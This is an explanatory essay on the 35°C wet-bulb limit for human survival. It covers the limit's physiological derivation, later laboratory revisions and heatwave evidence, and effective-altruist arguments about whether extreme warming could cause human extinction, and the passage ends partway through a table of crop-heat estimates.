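# The 35°C wet-bulb heat limit and the comparison of extinction risk from climate change and AI

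## What the 35°C wet-bulb limit says and how it was derived

The 35°C wet-bulb limit is a proposed upper limit on the combination of heat and humidity that a person can survive for more than a few hours. Wet-bulb temperature is the reading of a ventilated thermometer wrapped in wet cloth, which is the lowest temperature to which evaporation can cool a surface in the surrounding air. Climate scientists Steven Sherwood of the University of New South Wales and Matthew Huber of Purdue University proposed the limit in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress* (2010). They argued that people cannot adapt to conditions beyond it, and that very large global warming would push much of the inhabited world over it.

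The paper has readers well outside climate science who compare threats to humanity as a whole. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. They practise cause prioritisation, which means ranking problems by how much good an extra unit of money or work would do. Many are also longtermists, who hold that improving the prospects of people in the far future is among the most important moral tasks today. For a longtermist, extinction (the death of every human being) is far worse than a disaster that kills nearly everyone, because after extinction there would be no future people. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other event that permanently destroys most of humanity's potential.

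Climate change does not fit easily into such rankings. In *The existential risk space of climate change*, Huggel, Bouwer and colleagues (2022) observe that scholars of existential risk list it alongside nuclear war, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Yet they also note that the fifth assessment report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, never used the term "existential", and that very little research covers the extreme end of the risk. The 35°C wet-bulb limit appears to give that debate a reliable basis because it follows from physics and human anatomy, so this section examines how reliable it is.

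### Wet-bulb temperature and the body's heat balance

In saturated air no water evaporates from the cloth, so the wet-bulb temperature equals the ordinary air temperature. In drier air water evaporates, which lowers the reading. A wet-bulb temperature of 35°C therefore corresponds to an air temperature of 35°C at 100% relative humidity, about 39°C at 75% and about 45°C at 50%, according to tables in *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* (Vanos, Guzman-Echavarria and colleagues, 2023). Desert air can be very hot and still have a low wet-bulb temperature, which is only about 26°C at 53°C and 10% humidity.

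A human body stores whatever heat it produces and fails to shed:

S = M − W − (R + C + K + E)

Here S is the rate of heat storage, M is the heat from metabolism and W is the energy that goes into mechanical work. The terms in brackets are heat losses, with R for infrared radiation, C for convection to moving air, K for conduction to whatever the skin touches and E for the evaporation of sweat. R, C and K can each turn negative, and they do in hot places, where air and walls warmer than the skin heat it. Sweat then has to remove that heat as well as the body's own. If S stays above zero whatever the body does, core temperature keeps rising, and physiologists call this uncompensable heat stress. A survivability limit describes more severe conditions, which would raise core temperature to a lethal level within a stated time, usually six hours.

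Wet-bulb temperature earns its place because it settles the direction in which convection and evaporation together move heat. In a slightly simplified form of the equation that Lu and Romps (2023) give in *Is a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C the correct threshold for human survivability?*, the flow of heat F from sweat-covered skin to the air is

F = f(u) × [c(Tskin − Twb) + L(q(Tskin) − q(Twb))]

where Twb is the wet-bulb temperature, f(u) is a factor that grows with wind speed, c is the heat capacity of air, L is the heat that water absorbs as it evaporates, and q(T) is the moisture that saturated air holds at temperature T. The air's actual temperature and humidity have dropped out. If the skin is warmer than the wet-bulb temperature, both terms in the bracket are positive and the body loses heat. At equality both vanish, and with cooler skin both turn negative. Wind multiplies the flow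 but cannot reverse it, so past that point a fan only speeds up the heating.

This is also why Sherwood and Huber did not choose the indices that armies and employers use, such as wet-bulb globe temperature. How well people tolerate a given value of those indices depends on their clothing, their activity and how used to heat they are, none of which changes the sign of F.

### From skin temperature to a limit

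Sherwood and Huber start with a resting person, who generates about 100 watts of heat. Core body temperature stays near 37°C, varies slightly between individuals, and does not adapt to the local climate. The skin must be cooler than the core for metabolic heat to reach the surface, and the body normally keeps it at 35°C or below. By the second law of thermodynamics, an object cannot lose heat to surroundings whose wet-bulb temperature is higher than its own temperature, however wet or well ventilated it is. Skin at its normal temperature therefore cannot shed the 100 watts once the wet-bulb temperature passes 35°C. Infrared radiation is a separate channel, but it usually adds a little heat in such conditions, and they leave it out to err on the side of understating the stress.

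It takes about 3,500 joules to warm a kilogram of human tissue by 1°C, so a 70 kg body needs about 245,000 joules per degree. A hundred watts of body heat supplies 360,000 joules an hour. If none of it escapes, the body warms by roughly 1.5°C an hour and goes from 37°C to a lethal 42–43°C in about four hours.

In air at exactly 35°C wet-bulb, the body would warm more slowly than that, because the skin warms too, and skin at 36°C or 37°C begins to lose heat again. Sherwood and Huber allow for this but think it offers little protection. In the physiological studies they cite, skin temperatures of 37–38°C occur with core temperatures of 42–43°C, even in fit people accustomed to heat.

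The figure of 35°C also reflects two further adjustments, one downward and one upward. Heat leaves the body very inefficiently unless the wet-bulb temperature is at least 1–2°C below that of the skin, so a person could safely live with a sustained wet-bulb temperature of at most 34°C. A daily peak can be somewhat above this sustainable level, because people can store heat for a few hours and recover afterwards. But they can store only a little, and extreme humid heat persists. The wet-bulb temperature at night typically falls only 2–3°C below the daytime peak, and the next day's peak comes within about 1°C of the last. Sherwood and Huber therefore allow the peak to exceed the sustainable level by no more than 1–2°C, and arrive at a limit close to 35°C for the six-hourly peak, which matches normal skin temperature partly by coincidence.

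The most questionable assumption is that the skin stays at 35°C. Lu and Romps point out that an overheating body sends more blood to the skin, which lets it move the same heat across a smaller temperature difference between core and skin. Core temperature has to rise only when the skin comes close to 37°C, and a fit person can survive a core temperature a few degrees above normal. This makes the 2010 limit too low, but other assumptions make it too high. The limit assumes gale-force wind, whereas Lu and Romps calculate that at any moment 98% of people are in places with wind below 4 metres a second. It also assumes that people are at rest, which few outdoor workers are.

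Huber has since helped to list the 2010 model's faults in *Why not 35°C?* (Vecellio, Huber and Kenney, 2024). The paper notes that the model assumes skin is always completely wet, although real sweating levels off and clothing obstructs it. It also notes that volunteers in a climate chamber lost control of their core temperature at a wet-bulb temperature nearer 30.6°C in warm, humid air. Sherwood told Mother Jones for *Nonsurvivable* (2026) that the newer work "more accurately establishes where the true limits are". But the original thermodynamic argument still holds that evaporation stops cooling the body at a wet-bulb temperature somewhere near skin temperature.

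### How much warming would cross the limit

Sherwood and Huber's 2010 paper also examined wet-bulb temperatures in the recent climate. They took temperature, humidity and pressure for 1999–2008 from a reanalysis, which is a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a computer model on a global grid. They then calculated each year's highest wet-bulb temperature for locations on land between 60°S and 60°N. The most common annual peak was 26–27°C, and the highest were about 30°C, with a tiny fraction reaching 31°C. Deserts are too dry for their peaks to exceed those of the deep tropics, while the eastern United States and much of China match the tropics during summer heatwaves. Humans therefore have experience of only a rather narrow range of peak wet-bulb temperatures, even though they live in places with very different air temperatures.

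Convection probably sets the ceiling. When air near the ground becomes hot and humid enough relative to the air several kilometres up, it rises and forms storms that cool the surface. Global warming heats the upper air too, so the surface can become hotter and more humid before storms cool it.

Later work has confirmed the mechanism for the tropics. Zhang, Held and Fueglistaler (2021), in *Projections of Tropical Heat Stress Constrained by Atmospheric Dynamics*, found in 22 climate models that peak wet-bulb temperature there rises by about 1°C for each 1°C of tropical warming. The constraint is weaker further from the equator. Li and Tamarin-Brodsky (2025), in *Atmospheric stability sets maximum moist heat and convection in the midlatitudes*, show that a stable layer of air above the surface can delay storms for days while heat and moisture build up underneath, so nearly all midlatitude land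 exceeds the simple convective ceiling at its yearly peak.

The present-day maximum of 31°C is too low. In *The emergence of heat and humidity too severe for human tolerance*, Raymond, Matthews and Horton (2020) found many weather-station readings above 31°C and 33°C. Two stations had reported values above 35°C on several days, mostly for an hour or two at a time. The reanalysis that Sherwood and Huber used averages over areas too large to register such spikes, and its extremes around the Persian Gulf are 2–4°C too low. The station instruments have errors of 0.5–1°C, so the few 35°C readings are less certain than the general pattern.

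Sherwood and Huber ran a climate model with a simplified ocean at a range of carbon dioxide levels to see how peak wet-bulb temperatures would change. The peaks rose almost degree for degree with tropical temperature. Because the tropics warm more slowly than high latitudes, the peaks rose by 0.75°C for each 1°C of global-mean warming. In one run, the world was about 12°C warmer than in the model's version of the present, and the peaks were 9°C higher. Because the model had started out 1–2°C too low, they took this run to represent about 10°C of real warming. In this run, several regions pass 35°C every year, and Siberia has worse humid heat than anywhere in the tropics today.

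The paper's main results can be recovered by dividing the rise needed in peak wet-bulb temperature by 0.75, the rise per degree of global-mean warming. Raising all the peaks by 5°C would take the most humid places past 35°C, and this corresponds to a little under 7°C of global-mean warming. The most common peak, 26.5°C, would have to rise by 8.5°C to reach the limit, which corresponds to just over 11°C of warming. So small zones cross the limit at about 7°C of warming, and at 11–12°C those zones include most of the world's population as currently distributed. Both warming figures are relative to 1999–2008, when the world was already about 0.8°C warmer than in the late nineteenth century.

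The first crossing, which depends most on local spikes, now seems to require much less warming than the 2010 paper estimated. Raymond and colleagues estimate that land beside the Persian Gulf will reach 35°C at least once in thirty years when global-mean warming is about 2.3°C above pre-industrial levels, and *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* cites model studies that put occasional crossings there and in South Asia at 3–4°C. Part of the difference arises because these estimates count rare events, while the 2010 paper counted yearly ones. The 2010 figure for most of humanity has held up better. In a model world 10°C above pre-industrial levels, Lu and Romps find 26% of today's population living where the wet-bulb temperature passes 35°C in a typical year, which is compatible with a majority doing so after a couple of degrees more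 warming.

Sherwood and Huber made no new estimate of how likely such warming is. They cited central projections of 3–4°C by 2100 if emissions continued unchecked. They also noted that burning all available fossil fuel could produce 2.75 doublings of atmospheric carbon dioxide by 2300. At 4.5°C per doubling, the top of the range they quote, that would mean about 12°C of warming. In a 2010 Purdue University press release, *Researchers find future temperatures could exceed livable limits*, Sherwood called such temperatures very unlikely this century but possible in the next.

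### What the authors made of it

Sherwood and Huber say that their limit could be "a degree or two off" and that it probably overstates what people could bear in practice, since it applies to someone naked, drenched, at rest and out of the sun in a gale-force wind. Global-mean warming of only 3–4°C would, in some places, halve the margin between today's worst humid heat and 35°C, and people need that margin when they work, wear clothes or stand in still air.

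They concede that a place past the limit might remain habitable, mainly because of air conditioning, but they doubt that this would work for most of humanity. Billions of people could not afford it, it would not protect outdoor workers or most livestock, and power cuts would become life-threatening. They also consider the fossil record, which shows that mammals survived the Paleogene, tens of millions of years ago, when the world was perhaps 10°C warmer than now. The tropics were only 5–6°C warmer then, which implies typical annual wet-bulb peaks of 32–33°C, so most places would have stayed within a mammal's tolerance.

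Sherwood and Huber directed their argument at the models that economists used to weigh the costs of climate policy. These models typically put the damage from 10°C of warming at 10–30% of world GDP, about the same as setting the world economy back two decades. Sherwood and Huber thought this hardly comparable to losing nearly half of the planet's habitable land, and concluded that the models understated the danger. They did not predict extinction, and more than half of the habitable land would remain below the limit. Writers on existential risk later asked whether humanity could survive on that land.

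## How experiments and heatwave deaths revised the limit

The 35°C figure describes conditions that kill within hours. Most of the experiments that revised it measured an earlier point, the onset of uncompensable heat stress, when a steady core temperature starts to climb. A person past that point can still leave, cool down and recover.

Thermal physiologists distinguish at least three kinds of heat tolerance: comfort, heat balance, and normal function or survival (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025, *How hot is too hot for people*). Their temperature limits differ widely at about 50% humidity. A standard comfort model predicts that a young adult sitting indoors in trousers and a long-sleeved shirt will start to feel too warm above 26°C. In *Heat stress vulnerability and critical environmental limits for older adults*, Wolf, Cottle and colleagues (2023) found that young adults doing very light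 tasks in a climate chamber lost their heat balance at about 40°C. Vanos and colleagues calculate that a young adult resting in the shade would survive six hours at up to 43.3°C.

In wet-bulb terms, the chamber result is about 30.6°C and the survival limit is 33.6°C. News reports that the human limit has dropped from 35°C to about 31°C therefore compare the old survival limit with the chamber result, which marks a different event. On these figures, the survival limit at 50% humidity fell by only 1.4°C.

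### The Penn State experiments

The lower figures come mainly from a Penn State University project called PSU HEAT, in which researchers track volunteers' core temperature in a chamber with little air movement and no sun. *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity* (Xu, Rioux and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The researchers hold conditions constant for 30 minutes, then raise either the air temperature by 1°C or the water vapour pressure by 1 mmHg every five minutes. Core temperature stays almost level at first, and the researchers record the conditions at which it starts to rise as the critical limit.

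*Critical environmental limits for young, healthy adults (PSU HEAT Project)* covers 25 volunteers at two levels of effort, typical of minimal daily activity and slow walking. In *Evaluating the 35°C wet-bulb temperature adaptability threshold for young, healthy subjects*, Vecellio, Wolf and colleagues (2021) put the average critical limit for the lighter effort at a wet-bulb temperature of 30.55°C in air between 36°C and 40°C. No volunteer's limit reached a wet-bulb temperature of 35°C.

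Wolf and colleagues then compared 51 young adults, with an average age of 23, and 49 older adults, with an average age of 71. At 36°C, the young adults kept their heat balance up to 66% humidity and the older adults up to 54%, which correspond to wet-bulb temperatures of about 30.5°C and 28°C. In the driest air, the young adults lost their heat balance at 49°C and the older adults at 43°C, or about 25°C and 24°C wet-bulb. Sitting still raised the older adults' limit at 36°C slightly, to 59% humidity.

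The wet-bulb limit is lower in dry air because a different factor limits cooling. In humid air, only so much sweat can evaporate, and the rest drips off. In very hot, dry air, sweat evaporates freely, so cooling is limited by how much sweat a person can produce. Older people produce much less. The older volunteers sweated 77–92 grams per square metre of skin per hour, compared with 122–202 grams for the young.

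All of these people lived in central Pennsylvania, and people from hotter places may well tolerate more heat. The older volunteers were also well enough to take part safely, unlike many of the people who die in heatwaves.

The humid-air result dates back to at least 1905, much earlier than recent headlines suggest. *The Influence of High Air-Temperatures*, a notice published that year in a British medical journal, summarises experiments on people in still air who were stripped to the waist or wore light flannel. Their rectal temperature stayed normal until the wet-bulb reading reached about 88°F (31°C). At one degree Fahrenheit higher, it began to rise and showed no sign of stopping.

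### Whether the turning point is real

A body needs far longer than five minutes to settle at a new temperature, so a core temperature that starts to rise during a stepped test might still level off at a higher temperature. *Core temperature and heart rate at the upper limit* acknowledges that this sometimes happens just above the critical point. Using a thermal model and trials with 26 young adults at 42°C, Wang, Xu and colleagues argue in *Humidity Ramp Protocols Systematically Underestimate Human Heat Tolerance Limits* that stepped humidity tests set the limit too low.

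Meade, O'Connor and colleagues (2025), in *Validating new limits for human thermoregulation*, directly tested the stepped method, which laboratories had relied on for nearly fifty years without such a check. They used stepped increases to estimate the turning points of 12 volunteers, who later returned for exposures of up to nine hours just above or just below those points. According to the University of Ottawa's *New study validates lower limits of human heat tolerance*, the conditions above the turning point were 42°C at 57% humidity. In those conditions, core temperatures rose without levelling off, and many volunteers could not finish the nine hours.

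Air at 42°C and 57% humidity has a wet-bulb temperature of almost 34°C. If that was just above the volunteers' limit, as the university states, their limit was clearly higher than the Penn State average, although Grist reported that the experiment had confirmed a threshold of 26–31°C wet-bulb. The experiment is good evidence that stepped tests find a real limit, but weaker evidence that the limit is 31°C for everyone.

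Xu and colleagues, most of them at a US Army research institute, used a computer model that divides the body into six heated cylinders. They counted conditions as too hot if core temperature reached 38°C within six hours. Five of the six Penn State limits they checked fell inside the model's range. Between 35°C and 37°C, the model's humidity limit was somewhat higher than Penn State's, perhaps because the model overstates how well sweat cools skin that is already soaked.

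After a person crosses the boundary, the time to heat illness or death depends on how fast core temperature rises. In Wolf and colleagues' experiments it rose by an average of 0.6–0.7°C an hour, but the rate varied widely between people. Cottle, Lichter and colleagues, in *Core temperature responses to compensable versus uncompensable heat stress in young adults*, use 40.2°C as the accepted threshold for heat-related illness. Starting from 37°C, the average volunteer would reach it in about five hours. Stanford University's *When Heat Outpaces the Human Body* gives a range of roughly 3 to 10 hours for conditions just past the boundary. Reaching 43°C, which Vanos and colleagues treat as almost certain death, would take about nine hours at the average rate. Six hours just past the boundary is therefore a medical emergency for most people, but it does not meet the definition of a survivability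 limit.

### Holding the wet-bulb temperature at 35°C

If wet-bulb temperature alone decided survival, people should fare equally well in any air at 35°C wet-bulb. At the University of Sydney, Cheng, McCahon and colleagues, in *Human physiology at the upper limit of extreme heat exposure*, tested this on healthy adults aged 18 to 40, having planned for 12 men and 12 women. The volunteers first spent seven days adapting to heat. The trial's registration, ANZCTR's *Exploring how the human body responds to extreme heat* (2024), specifies 90 minutes a day of treadmill running at 40°C and 50% humidity. They then sat in the chamber on separate days, in minimal clothing and with as much water as they wanted, at three combinations with the same wet-bulb temperature:

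- 38°C and 81% humidity
- 46°C and 46% humidity
- 54°C and 26% humidity

Each session ended after three hours, or earlier if rectal temperature reached 39°C or symptoms became severe. The researchers extended the last hour's temperature trend to estimate when each person would have reached 40.5°C, the threshold they used for heat stroke. On average, people in the 38°C sessions would have taken about three hours longer to reach it than people in the 46°C sessions, and four hours longer than people in the 54°C sessions. Their skin at the end of a session was also 1.0°C cooler than in the 46°C sessions and 1.9°C cooler than in the 54°C sessions.

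These times are projections because no one stayed until heat stroke, and a straight line may not describe the later stages well. The ranking of the three conditions is much more reliable, and it held when the researchers allowed for the after-effects of earlier sessions. The 2010 assumptions of fully wet skin and negligible infrared radiation are least accurate at 54°C, where a person must sweat far more to keep the skin wet, and the chamber walls also radiate heat.

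The Sydney plan is also relevant to the humid end of the 2010 limit. The researchers expected core temperature to rise by about 0.5°C an hour at 38°C and 0.9°C an hour at 54°C when they chose their sample size. At 0.5°C an hour, a person's core temperature would rise from 37°C to about 40°C in six hours, which is very dangerous but well below 43°C. The measured gap between the two conditions was wider than those rates imply. Young, seated, heat-adapted people might therefore survive somewhat longer in humid air at 35°C wet-bulb than Sherwood and Huber supposed, which fits Lu and Romps's point that skin sheds more heat as it warms.

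### What heat-balance models add

No laboratory can ethically heat people until they die, so survivability limits have to come from calculation. Vanos and colleagues use the body's heat balance with a cap on evaporation:

S = M + H − min(Eair, Esweat)

S and M are stored and metabolic heat, as before, and H is the heat gained from hot air, surroundings and sun. Eair is the most evaporative cooling the air allows, and Esweat is the most the person's sweating can supply. The actual evaporative cooling is the smaller of the two. Conditions count as unsurvivable if the stored heat would raise core temperature from 37°C to 43°C within the chosen time. For a 70 kg person over six hours, that takes a surplus of only about 68 watts.

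The model's inputs include age (through sweating capacity), sun or shade, clothing, wind and humidity. The table gives the highest air temperature at which the model predicts adults would survive six hours in the shade, with the wet-bulb temperature in parentheses. The second column gives the highest air temperature under a fixed 35°C wet-bulb limit.

| Relative humidity | Air temperature at 35°C wet-bulb | Young adult | Adult over 65 |
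|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 60°C | 53.2°C (25.8°C) | 46.4°C (21.9°C) |
| 25% | about 55°C | 49.9°C (31.3°C) | 45.4°C (27.8°C) |
| 50% | about 45°C | 43.3°C (33.6°C) | 42.1°C (32.6°C) |
| 75% | about 39°C | 38.0°C (34.0°C) | 37.4°C (33.4°C) |
| 100% | 35°C | 34.3°C (34.3°C) | 34.0°C (34.0°C) |

The old 35°C limit is off by about a degree in humid air but far too high in desert air, because no one can sweat as fast as such dry air can evaporate the sweat.

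The model may set the humid limits slightly too low for young adults because it holds skin temperature constant, whereas real skin warms and then loses more heat. It may also set the limits too high for older people. In the model, age lowers the limit by less than a degree when humidity is above 75%, but Wolf and colleagues' older volunteers lost their heat balance at wet-bulb temperatures 2–3°C below the young group's, even in fairly humid air. Losing heat balance is a different endpoint from the model's limit, but such a large age gap in one makes such a small gap in the other hard to believe.

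Vanos and colleagues also calculate liveability, the hardest activity a person can keep up without storing heat. This matters because people cannot sit still through every hot day. At 25°C in the shade, a young adult can run in dry air but can only do something like dancing in humid air. At high humidity and about 35.5°C, no activity beyond sitting is safe.

### Deaths far below 35°C

A newer physiology-based model, HEAT-Lim, applies this approach to past weather. Sarah Perkins-Kirkpatrick and colleagues used it to study six heatwaves between 2003 and 2024, according to EMJ's *Deadly Heat Stress Thresholds Cooler Than Previously Thought*. The University of Sydney's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring* (2026) announced the results in April 2026. None of the heatwaves came near 35°C wet-bulb. According to ANU's *Deadly heat stress conditions already occurring*, peak wet-bulb temperatures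 in the cities studied ranged from 24.32°C in Phoenix to 30.85°C in Larkana, Pakistan. Peak air temperatures ranged from 41.53°C in Mount Isa, Australia, to 46.73°C in Phoenix. All six heatwaves were potentially deadly for older people, and the Mother Jones article puts their death toll in the thousands and probably much higher.

Phoenix shows why a single wet-bulb figure misleads. Its wet-bulb temperature of 24°C would be harmless in humid air, but its peak air temperature was slightly above 46.4°C, the six-hour limit that Vanos and colleagues give for a shaded older adult in very dry air.

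However, the researchers found extreme risk for people over 65 on the assumption that they could not reach shade or cooling, and most people can. A model run on weather data also cannot establish what killed any particular person. Vanos and colleagues count only deaths from heat stroke, which are a fraction of heat-related deaths. Hearts and kidneys can fail under the strain well before core temperature reaches 43°C, so some people die in conditions that the models class as survivable.

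The conflict between laboratory findings and death records is also unresolved. Humidity matters a great deal in every chamber experiment, but Vanos and colleagues note that most statistical studies of heat deaths find little association with it. They consider this an important gap in the research. Until researchers resolve it, a wet-bulb threshold is a poor tool for predicting how many people a heatwave will kill.

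### What survives of the 2010 claim

*Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat* reports, citing Raymond and colleagues, that 21 weather stations have recorded wet-bulb temperatures of 35°C or more. No one seems to have linked mass deaths to these readings. That does not refute Sherwood and Huber, because most of the readings were too brief to test their limit. Even a resting body that shed no heat would warm by only about 3°C in two hours.

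People still live in places where heat has exceeded the lower thresholds. The same paper applies a curve fitted to the Penn State results to station records from 1970 to 2020, and finds that 357 stations, about 4% of those examined, had at least one six-hour spell of uncompensable heat. They are mostly around the Persian Gulf and Red Sea, on the plains of northern India and Pakistan, and in deserts such as the Sonoran. The frequency of such spells roughly doubled over the period. According to the paper, only populations already adapted to heat have faced such conditions so far.

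Marino (2026), in *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance*, argues that the chamber results refine the theoretical limit without contradicting it. That seems right for humid air. A wet-bulb temperature of 35°C, give or take a degree or two, remains a reasonable estimate of the most that a healthy resting adult could survive for six hours without cooling. But people are not necessarily safe below that temperature, especially if they are old or in hot, dry places.

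Replacing 35°C with 31°C would instead overstate the danger if people read 31°C as the point of death. W. Larry Kenney, who leads the Penn State work, described 31°C in a Penn State announcement as the point at which to "start to get concerned" about young, healthy people in humid regions. Any fixed threshold also leaves out what people do about the heat. *Simplicity lacks robustness when projecting heat-health outcomes in a changing climate* argues that the 35°C threshold can understate the danger to people who are old, ill or working, and overstate it for people who have the technology to live in harsh climates.

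## The argument that humanity would survive extreme heat

Even in Sherwood and Huber's hottest model run, more than half of the habitable land stays below 35°C wet-bulb. Effective altruists who write about climate change use this result to argue that enough people would survive very large warming for humanity to continue. They grant that such warming could kill or drive out people across the tropics, but expect enough others to survive elsewhere.

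### MacAskill's version and Halstead's

The philosopher William MacAskill makes a short version of this argument in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), his book in defence of longtermism. *On MacAskill's What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (Schliesser, 2022) quotes the main passage. MacAskill says that nobody knows what a world more than 7°C warmer would be like, because most research stops below 5°C. He expects warming of 7–10°C to bring severe heat stress and drought to many poor farming countries in the tropics. Yet he finds it "hard to see how even this could lead directly to civilisational collapse". His main reason concerns food. He says that tropical farmers have some room to adapt, temperate regions would suffer less, and frozen land further north would thaw. He treats heat more briefly, as a problem for outdoor workers, and does not discuss in this passage whether it could kill them.

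John Halstead makes the full argument about heat in *Climate Change & Longtermism*, a report he wrote in 2021 and 2022 as research for MacAskill's book. Halstead takes 35°C wet-bulb as a hard survival limit and reproduces Sherwood and Huber's map of a world 11°C above pre-industrial levels. In that world, he writes, heat would turn lethal at some time of year where most people now live. But he argues that some people could migrate to higher latitudes and high ground, which would remain habitable, while others could stay in the tropics in air-conditioned buildings. He writes, "Humanity would be much diminished, though we would survive." If anything, he slightly overstates the effect of 11°C of warming, because Sherwood and Huber's own estimate of the warming needed to make heat lethal where most people now live works out at 12–13°C above pre-industrial levels.

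Matthew Huber, one of the two people who proposed the limit, commented on Halstead's report and is the first expert reviewer Halstead thanks. But Halstead takes sole responsibility for the report's views, and the acknowledgement doesn't mean that Huber accepts the report's estimate of extinction risk.

In a 2011 article on catastrophic climate change, the economist Martin Weitzman gave 10°C as an illustrative level of warming that would threaten civilisation, relying mainly on the same 2010 paper by Sherwood and Huber. But he added that such warming "might not necessarily mean the end of Homo sapiens as a species". Halstead quotes this and agrees.

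### The odds of that much warming

In 2022, Halstead estimated that existing policies would most likely lead to about 2.7°C of warming above pre-industrial levels, with about a 5% chance of 4°C and a well below 1% chance of 6°C. The chance of 6°C had once seemed to be above 10%. He attributes the drop to cheaper clean technology, stronger climate policy and better estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide.

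For warming near 10°C, he considers a case in which people burn all the fossil fuel they could ever recover, which he puts at up to 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. This would take about 400 years and raise carbon dioxide to around 1,600 parts per million (ppm), compared with 415 when he wrote. The most likely result is 7°C of warming, with a 1 in 6 chance of more than about 9.6°C. He gives the whole scenario a 1 in 500,000 chance of ever happening. He then supposes, against his own view, that 10°C would kill everyone:

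1/500,000 × 1/6 = 1/3,000,000

A second sum covers a possible tipping point. A 2019 modelling study by Tapio Schneider and others found that banks of low cloud, which reflect sunlight, could break up once carbon dioxide passes about 1,200 ppm. That would add 8°C to the 5°C of warming that had already happened. Scientists disagree about whether this is realistic, so Halstead gives it even odds. He puts the chance of ever passing 1,200 ppm at about 1 in 100,000, and again supposes that everyone would die:

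1/100,000 × 1/2 = 1/200,000

He also considers a runaway greenhouse, in which warming feeds on itself until the oceans evaporate. In most of the models he surveys, this would take far more carbon dioxide than fossil fuels could supply. But one researcher told him that burning all fossil fuels would carry a 10% risk of a runaway or of a milder "moist" greenhouse. That estimate would put the overall risk at 1 in 5 million.

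The results of these calculations depend mostly on the emissions estimates. The 1 in 500,000 figure comes from what Halstead calls a rough back-of-the-envelope model, and he knows of no published estimate for emissions so extreme. From the published forecasts, he concludes only that the chance of burning 3 trillion tonnes by 2100 is "well below 1%", so it could still be far higher than 1 in 500,000. If the true chance over all time were 1 in 1,000, his first calculation would give 1 in 6,000.

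He also leaves out the middle cases. Suppose that people burn 2 trillion tonnes of carbon, that warming scales with the amount burned, and that the uncertainty keeps the same proportional spread as in his figures. The chance of passing 9.6°C is then roughly 1 in 100. If there were even a 1 in 1,000 chance of burning that much, this case alone would add a risk of 1 in 100,000, about thirty times his first total. These odds are invented, but they show that even a small chance of burning that much carbon could add far more risk than the published figure.

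The calculations also overstate the risk in one respect, by equating 10°C of warming with extinction, which Halstead does not believe. His argument is stronger without them. If people would survive 10°C of warming, the direct risk of extinction is low however likely that much warming is.

### What the lower limits change

Halstead wrote before most of the research that lowered the limit. The Penn State limit for young adults in humid air is about 31°C wet-bulb, 4°C below the old figure. None of these authors calculates how much this changes his argument, but a rough calculation is possible. Peak wet-bulb temperatures rise by 0.75°C for each degree of global-mean warming, so heat would pass the lower limit with about 5°C less warming. At about 6°C above 1999–2008, instead of 11–12°C, most people would live in places where heat passes the limit. That is nearly 7°C above pre-industrial levels,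 Halstead's central estimate for burning all the fuel. In his worst case, most people would therefore be exposed to such heat under the central estimate of warming, rather than only at the unlucky end of the range.

A lower extinction threshold would barely change his estimate. Setting it at 7°C would raise the second factor in his first calculation from 1 in 6 to about 1 in 2, and the result from 1 in 3 million to 1 in a million. No physiological finding could raise the result above 1 in 500,000, because the second factor cannot exceed one.

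Halstead's argument is also about death, not the loss of heat balance, so it is fairer to use Vanos and colleagues' six-hour survivability limit for young adults, which is around 34°C wet-bulb in humid air. Lowering the limit by 1°C reduces the 11–12°C of warming only to about 10°C.

Exposure to the lower threshold begins much earlier. In *Greatly enhanced risk to humans as a consequence of empirically determined lower…*, Vecellio, Kong and colleagues (2023) applied the Penn State limits to 12 climate models that they had corrected against past weather. They measured exposure in person-hours, the number of people past the limit multiplied by the hours each spends there. The figures are annual totals for the population projected for 2050, with warming measured from pre-industrial levels.

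| Global-mean warming | Person-hours above 35°C wet-bulb | Person-hours above the Penn State limits |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 9 million | 44 billion |
| 2°C | 21 million | 86 billion |
| 3°C | 819 million | 350 billion |
| 4°C | 5.6 billion | 1,080 billion |

At 4°C of warming, about 2.7 billion people would spend at least 56 hours a year past the limit, the equivalent of a week of eight-hour days. About 364 million people would spend the equivalent of three months of such days past it. Lahore would have about 1,000 hours a year, Delhi 560 and Chicago 32. These figures probably overstate the danger to healthy people who are used to heat and understate it for people who are old, ill or working in the sun.

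The worst-affected city in the study is Al Hudaydah in Yemen, which would spend about 2,400 hours a year above the limit at 4°C of warming. This would make outdoor life there miserable and often dangerous, and Vecellio and colleagues conclude that people would have to rely on air conditioning. But even Al Hudaydah would be below the limit for nearly three-quarters of the year, which would give people a chance to recover. In 2022, wet-bulb temperatures in Jacobabad, Pakistan, reached 33°C on several days during a long heatwave, and Vecellio and colleagues cite only 90 reported deaths in its immediate aftermath. The true toll was probably higher, but still far below the city's population.

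Siberia is harder to reconcile with the claim that high latitudes would escape. In Sherwood and Huber's hottest run, at about 10°C of warming, peak wet-bulb temperatures in Siberia exceed today's tropical peaks of about 30–31°C, so a heatwave there would pass the point at which young adults lose their heat balance. Many older people would die, and heavy outdoor work would have to stop. Halstead's word "spared" is therefore too strong for the high latitudes, but they would still be survivable, because these peaks stay below 35°C and occur only in the worst hours of a year that is mostly far cooler. Heat alone could cause extinction only by killing every group of people on Earth, including those on high plateaus and near the poles, and no model run described here comes close to that.

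### Food and work where people could still live

A refuge has to feed people as well as stay below the survivability limit. Halstead found no systematic study of how much warming would end farming, so he made his own estimate. He took 40°C as lethal to the main food crops, a little below the 42–47°C limits reported in the literature, and chose two cities in each of five regions that together grow 70% of the world's cereals. For each city, he estimated how much warming would push temperatures past 40°C for more than eight months of the year, leaving too little time for even a four-month crop. The table also gives his figures for the smaller, local warming that would make summers lethal to crops. Both sets of figures measure warming from present-day temperatures.

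| City | Local warming that makes summer lethal to crops | Global-mean warming that rules out eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Kochi | not given | 9°C |
| New Delhi | not given | 10°C |
| Málaga | about 6°C | 10°C |
| Houston | 5°C | 10°C |
| Guangzhou | 3°C | 11°C |
| Calgary | 14°C | 15°C |
| Edinburgh | 17°C | 20°C |
| Moscow | 13°C | 20°C |
| Yakutsk | 13°C | 30°C |
| Shenyang | 10°C | 31°C |

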